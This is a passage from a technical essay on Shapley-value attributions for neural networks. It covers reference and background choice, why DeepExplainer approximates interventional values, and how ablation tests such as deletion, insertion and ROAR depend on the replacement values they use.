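For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes plus noise. They first fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional values did. But when they switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features, interventional values did about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the main step in estimating the conditional values took six hours. So when the aim is discovery, changing how the model is trained may be easier than changing the value function, at least for linear models.

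Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question either. They used linear models and defined each feature's true credit as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. This is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so conditional values were bound to do worse whenever features were correlated.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey says that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms the user prefers. I think this goes too far, because the thermometer example has a right answer once we know whether the engineer or the scientist is asking. Sarpong and Commey also warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is true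 of claims about the world, but it doesn't contradict Janzing and colleagues, who make causal claims only about the program.

### Why DeepExplainer can't give conditional values

DeepExplainer approximates interventional values. Deep SHAP's developers say they focus on the interventional version because it is the closest to their method and doesn't require estimating the features' joint distribution.

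DeepExplainer still has the problem of unrealistic inputs, even though it runs the network only on the explicand and the references. For the model 101x₁ − 100x₂, the multipliers are the weights. With the explicand (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives credits of 101 and −100, and the reference (1, 1) gives zeros. The averages, 50.5 and −50, are the exact interventional values. Because the two features are equal in the data, the data determine only the sum of the weights, but DeepExplainer uses each weight separately.

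Integrated gradients has the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the dimmed photographs along its path are more realistic than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require. But the gradient at each point still measures how the output would change if one feature changed alone. In our example, the path from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains only inputs with x₁ = x₂, but the credits are again 101 and −100.

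No choice of background can make DeepExplainer a conditional method, whatever the background's size and even if each explicand has its own. Conditional values require a different set of references for each group of features S, but DeepExplainer uses the same references for every group. For the model f = x₁, the weight on x₂ is zero, so DeepExplainer gives x₂ zero credit against every reference, whereas its conditional credit is 0.25.

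Shuffling each column of the background separately makes the features independent, so the two versions agree, but it also adds unrealistic references. In the example, it produces the rows (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, and half of these are impossible. Both versions then give credits of 0.5 and 0, but only because the conditional answer has changed to match the interventional one.

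A user who wants conditional values for a deep network needs another method. Frye and colleagues tested two. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features realistically. The other trains a second network g to predict the original network's output from the features in S alone, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x)-g(x_S)|^2\,\bigr]$$

over random inputs and groups of features. On handwritten digits, this error was 0.012 for the second network, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for interventional filling. The scores are useful for comparing ways to estimate conditional values, but they can't show that conditional values are the right target, because the conditional expectation is what minimises the error. The second network also needs training again for every model a user wants to explain, and any mistakes it makes will appear in the attributions.

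### Backgrounds similar to the explicand

Choosing references that resemble the explicand makes the mixed inputs more realistic. If the reference for the child is another child, 120 cm tall and weighing 22 kg, the mixtures have body mass indexes of about 17 and 14, both plausible for a young child. Chen and colleagues, who proposed backgrounds clustered by age and sex, say that this "could potentially reduce" the use of off-manifold inputs, but they don't present the reduction as a measured result.

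Choosing references similar to the explicand changes what the attributions explain. Comparing the child with an adult explains why their predicted risks differ, while comparing two children explains a much smaller difference and shows almost nothing about the effect of growing up. When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, any reference that differs from the explicand in one feature also differs in the other and produces impossible mixtures. Only references that match the explicand on both features avoid these mixtures, and with those references neither feature gets any credit.

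Strong but imperfect correlation is nearly as restrictive. Suppose two features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Given the value of one, the other has a standard deviation of only about 0.14. To keep the mixed inputs within two of these smaller standard deviations of the expected value, the references have to lie within about 0.28 of the explicand. For an explicand two standard deviations above the mean, only about 3% of the data is that close. Comparing the explicand with that 3% can't explain why it differs from an average case.

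Matching references to the input on a few features can also leave unrealistic combinations among the others. Two 70-year-old men may have very different kidney function, and swapping one of several related blood measurements between them could still produce a combination that no patient could have. For images, choosing references from the same class does little to prevent unrealistic mixtures, because combining half of one handwritten 3 with half of another rarely produces a 3.

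### Adding up the credits of correlated features

Users who want to keep a broad comparison can add up the credits of strongly correlated features and report the total. In the example, the two credits sum to 0.5 for all four models and both value functions. This is partly because the models have no other features, but DeepExplainer's total for two copied features is stable in larger networks too. Moving weight from one copy to the other in the network's first layer doesn't change the internal values that any real input produces, so the Rescale multipliers beyond that layer and the sum of the two credits stay the same.

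For exact Shapley values, summing the attributions of a feature's copies afterwards may not be enough in a nonlinear network, because the calculation still uses inputs that take some copies from the explicand and others from the reference. Treating the copies as a single player avoids these mixtures, since the whole group then comes from either the explicand or the reference. The group can still clash with features outside it.

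Deep SHAP's developers use a similar rule for sets of genes, adding up the credits in each set and adjusting for genes that belong to more than one. They chose the sets by biological pathway, but a user worried about unrealistic mixtures could group features by correlation instead. The total doesn't show which member of the group the network relies on, so a user who wants to know that, like the engineer with two thermometers, still needs the individual interventional credits.

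## How to test whether one reference choice is better than another

Most published attempts to show that one reference works better than another use an ablation test. The test replaces the features that an attribution ranks highest and records how the model's output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. But the replacement values are themselves a reference, and which values are used can determine the result.

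### Deletion and insertion

The most common ablation test is called deletion:

1. Rank the explicand's features from the highest credit to the lowest.
2. Set the top feature to a replacement value and run the network on the result.
3. Replace the second feature as well, run the network again, and continue until none of the explicand's values are left.
4. Add up the outputs. A lower total is better, because it means the output fell early.

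Insertion instead starts with an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the explicand's features, highest-ranked first. A higher total is better.

We can run the deletion test on the two-input network max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the explicand (1, 1). The reference (1, 0) gives x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 1, so it ranks x₂ first. The reference (0, 1) reverses the credits and the ranking.

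| Replacement values in the test | Total with x₂ first, as (1, 0) ranks them | Total with x₁ first, as (0, 1) ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Of the two references, the one the test uses for the replacement values scores better. With (0, 0), two opposite rankings get the same score.

### Why the replacement decides the winner

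For a linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever the test has already replaced. If the test replaces the features in the order 1, 2, …, d, the outputs add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Bigl[f(x)-\sum_{i\le k}c_i\Bigr]=d\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,c_i .$$

The first drop counts d times and the last counts once, so the total is lowest when the largest drops come first. Because cᵢ is also feature i's Shapley value against the reference r, no reference can score better in a linear model than the one the test uses for its replacement values. Another reference can at best tie with it, by ranking the features in an equally good order.

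In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in two cases that the best feature ranking depends on how the test replaces features. When the test replaces features with zero, the best ranking orders them by wᵢxᵢ, as integrated gradients with a zero reference does. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best ranking depends only on the weights. Their proof gives this second ranking in the wrong order. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so the output falls only for features with negative weights, and the lowest weight should come first. This mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

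They also tested trained image classifiers. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, they used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a series of patches.

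Insertion gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each intermediate image was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images they class as out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from more ordinary ones. The steadier rankings may therefore be a poor reason to prefer insertion, because the highest score may go to whichever method produces familiar images soonest, whatever the replacement.

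A neutral replacement would solve the problem, but Picard and colleagues found none among the usual candidates. Replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. With some replacements, a ResNet50 confidently assigned classes even to images that contained nothing but replacement pixels.

Filling the gaps with a generative model has a different problem, because the model can put back the feature that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow, and the score will hardly change even though the attribution was right.

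Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that sets every activation in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the images ordinary. The blank images varied greatly between networks, so no single one could be used for all of them. Zero activation is also only one definition of absence. A test that uses this image will tend to favour references that resemble it, for the same reason as in the linear model.

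### The older-male background in the NHANES test

Chen and colleagues used an ablation test to support their choice of background for the NHANES mortality network. They ranked the features using two backgrounds, the general population and older men, then replaced the top-ranked features with the average values for older men. The older-male background did substantially better for features that raised the predicted risk and for those that lowered it.

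For a linear model, the older-male background could not have scored worse than another background, because its attributions are the same as those computed against the older-male average. The NHANES network is nonlinear, so the result wasn't certain, but the test still gave this background a large advantage.

In the invented risk score from the section on populations, the top feature can depend on the replacement. The score has no intercept, and the active 74-year-old man scores 83. His top feature is age when the background is everyone, but high blood pressure when the background is older men without high blood pressure.

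| Replacement values | Score after replacing age | Score after replacing blood pressure | Background that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for everyone | 59 | 75 | Everyone |
| Averages for older men without high blood pressure | 77 | 73 | Older men without high blood pressure |

Chen and colleagues chose their replacement deliberately, to test whether the attributions identified which features matter "relative to other older males". The test is a reasonable check of that. It shows that the older-male background gives a better ranking for a question about older men, but not that this was the right question to ask.

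### Comparisons on tables and photographs

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, ranging from criminal defendants' records with 11 features to motion-sensor readings with 561. It used four attribution methods, including Deep SHAP and integrated gradients. The test replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the F1 score fell. F1 is a measure of classification performance that remains useful when one class is much larger than the other.

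No reference was best in every case. On average, four did about equally well: a constant, a blurred copy of the row, Gaussian noise centred on the explicand, and an expectation over training rows. Uniform noise and the farthest input often did little better than a random control, if at all. Uniform noise had done well in an earlier ablation test on photographs, so which references do poorly also depends on the type of data.

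Some of the ties may have occurred because three of the four leading references were nearly the same input. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so if their constant reference was zero, it was also the training mean of those features. Their blurred reference mixed unrelated columns and was averaged over 1,000 random column orders, which probably left something close to a constant.

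Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they follow the data distribution. The poor results for uniform noise and the farthest input support this idea, but a test that replaced features with different values might not. The F1 score is also hard to interpret here, because an attribution explains the network's output whether or not the prediction is correct, and replacing features can turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Haug and colleagues also used networks with a single hidden layer, because deeper ones tend to dampen noise in the input, so their results may not apply to deep networks.

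In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They scored each reference by DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They tried each one with ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from reference to explicand, and with two variants that follow other paths. The guided variant changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Their own spectral variant introduces the broad structure of the image before the fine detail.

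| Method | Zero reference | Mean reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With ordinary integrated gradients, the blurred reference scores almost twice as high as the zero (black) reference. With the spectral variant, the zero reference does best, so the first row doesn't show that blurred references are better than black ones in general.

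Kim and colleagues point out that their method's scores vary least across the three references. This is useful to a user who only cares about the score, but it doesn't show that the three attribution maps agree. In the two-input network, opposite rankings got the same score when the replacement was (0, 0).

They also say that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels biases that come from altering the images. In a linear model, the subtraction can't remove the dependence on the replacement, because the feature ranking with the lowest deletion score also has the highest insertion score. Picard and colleagues tested the same difference, called symmetric relevance gain, with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods on ResNet50. The ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement.

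Other results from Kim and colleagues show a similar reversal. They also ran ROAD, an ablation test designed to fill in removed pixels without letting the shape of the removed region reveal the class. On ResNet18, an attribution method called SAMP beat integrated gradients on DiffID by 0.288 to 0.159, but lost to it on ROAD by 0.120 to 0.151. The two tests may differ in more than how they replace pixels, but a researcher who ran only one would have preferred a different method depending on which test it was.

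### Retraining after removal

Some researchers retrain the network so that inputs with replaced features resemble its training data. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) replaces the top-ranked pixels of each image with mean values, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. It rates an attribution higher when accuracy falls more. The new network can learn that the replacement carries no information, so the exact replacement value should matter less.

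However, ROAR no longer tests the network that the user wanted to explain. Suppose that network uses only one of the two matching thermometers from the previous section, and the attribution correctly gives it all the credit. After ROAR removes that thermometer, the new network can learn to use the other one. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, and the correct attribution gets a bad score. ROAR measures which features carry information that the others don't, which is a property of the data. It also requires training many networks, one for each combination of attribution method and percentage of removed pixels.

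### Fixing the background to test the computation

An ablation test is more useful when the user has already chosen the background. Suppose a bank has chosen 200 accepted applicants as its background and wants to know whether Deep SHAP or Kernel SHAP gives better attributions. The test can draw its replacement values from those 200 applicants without favouring either method, because both approximate the same quantity.

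Even then, the test checks only the order of the features, so credits of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same score as credits of 0.6 and 0.4. Comparing the attributions with exact Shapley values for the same background is a better test because it also checks the amounts. With 16 features there are 65,536 subsets of features, so 100 references take about 6.6 million network runs, which is feasible for a small network. With more features, the user can compare against sampling estimates, as suggested earlier for DeepExplainer.

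*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) does both. It explains neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature along a rod, and predict another function, such as the temperature a little later. The players in the Shapley calculation are small regions of the input. The paper uses exact Shapley values for up to 16 regions, and for more than 16 it mostly uses a sampling estimate based on 300,000 runs of the network.

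For DeepExplainer, a comparison with exact Shapley values would reveal the errors that the Rescale rule introduces. It would not show which reference to choose, because exact values exist for every reference. Choosing the reference with the smallest error would be a mistake, because using the explicand itself as the reference makes both the error and every credit zero.

### A faithfulness score that depends on the reference

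Stiller and colleagues also report a faithfulness score that doesn't require exact values. They draw 10,000 random groups of regions and check how well the sum of the credits in each group predicts the change in output when the network gets only that group:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-m\bigr)^2},$$

where m is the average change over the groups. A score of 1 means that adding up credits predicts every change perfectly. Because v fills the absent regions from the explanation's own reference, a high score shows only that the credits fit that reference.

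The score can also favour a trivial reference. In the two-input network, exact Shapley values against (1, 0) or (0, 1) get an R² of 1, because only one feature differs from the reference and there is no joint effect to divide. Against (0, 0), where the two features have a joint effect, the score is 1/3 if the four groups have equal weight. Someone choosing by this score would therefore reject (0, 0), the only one of the three references that shows the network needs both inputs.

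R² can be a weak guide even for comparing methods with a fixed reference. Stiller and colleagues tested attribution methods on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, with the input divided into 256 regions. A sampling method with a small budget got a median R² of 0.944, close to the 0.971 for integrated gradients. But the sampling method's credits had a correlation of only 0.596 with the 300,000-run estimate, compared with 0.997 for integrated gradients.

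### Models with known answers

A synthetic model can give us some correct credits without a long computation. If we write a function that ignores one of its features, that feature's interventional credit must be zero against every reference, so any other value means there is an error in the computation. But the correct credits for the features the function does use depend on the reference. A benchmark that ranks references by how closely they match the "true" credits therefore depends on the reference used to calculate those credits.

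It's also easy to confuse what is true of the data with what is true of the network. Stiller and colleagues tested their explainer on two physical equations with known solutions. In the heat equation, the temperature at a point depends mostly on the initial temperatures nearby, and the attributions matched the exact formula. In the advection equation, a flow carries everything at a constant speed, so the value at a point depends only on the initial value at one place upstream. The attributions gave that place some credit, but they gave even more to the point itself, whose initial value has no effect in the correct solution.

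Stiller and colleagues trace this to connections in the network that pass the input at each point directly to the output at the same point. On their account, the attributions correctly revealed a flaw in the network. If we had compared the attributions only with the equation, we would have counted this as an error in the explanation. To test an explainer properly, we need to know the function that the network computes, not just the process that produced its training data.

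### Human judgement

An attribution map should highlight the parts of the picture that the network uses, which may not include the object. If a network classifies huskies by the snow in the picture, a correct map would highlight the snow. Most viewers would still prefer an incorrect map that highlights the dog, because people often judge maps by whether they highlight the object.

Automated versions of this test have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues measured how well attribution maps overlapped with boxes people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. On ResNet18, SAMP came third out of ten methods on DiffID and last on overlap with the boxes. The box test doesn't require replacing any pixels, but low overlap could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network is using the background.

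People are better at judging which comparison to make than at judging the resulting attribution map. A doctor can say whether to compare a patient with all men of his age or only healthy ones, and a refused borrower can say which applicants they want to be compared with. These answers are direct evidence about which comparison is relevant, and people can give them without seeing any attributions. The comparison should be chosen before the attributions are computed, as in Merrick and Taly's procedure.

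### Testing a comparison on a task

A comparison of backgrounds can have a right answer if the attributions are for a specific task. Frye and colleagues tested value functions on a task with a known answer in their outlier experiment, and the same design would work for backgrounds.

For example, researchers could train several hiring models, some of which reject women because of their sex. They would give auditors explanations of decisions about men, using an all-male background for one group of auditors and a mixed background for another. A third group would see only the predictions, since some auditors might spot the discrimination without explanations. The researchers would then count how many auditors in each group identified the discriminatory models.

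The models should be small enough to compute exact Shapley values, so that errors in the computation don't affect the result. The researchers should also fix the backgrounds and the scoring in advance. We expect the all-male background to do badly because it gives sex no credit.

If the mixed background did better, that would be good evidence for using it in discrimination audits. It wouldn't show which background to use when advising rejected men on how to improve their applications, where an all-male background might work better.
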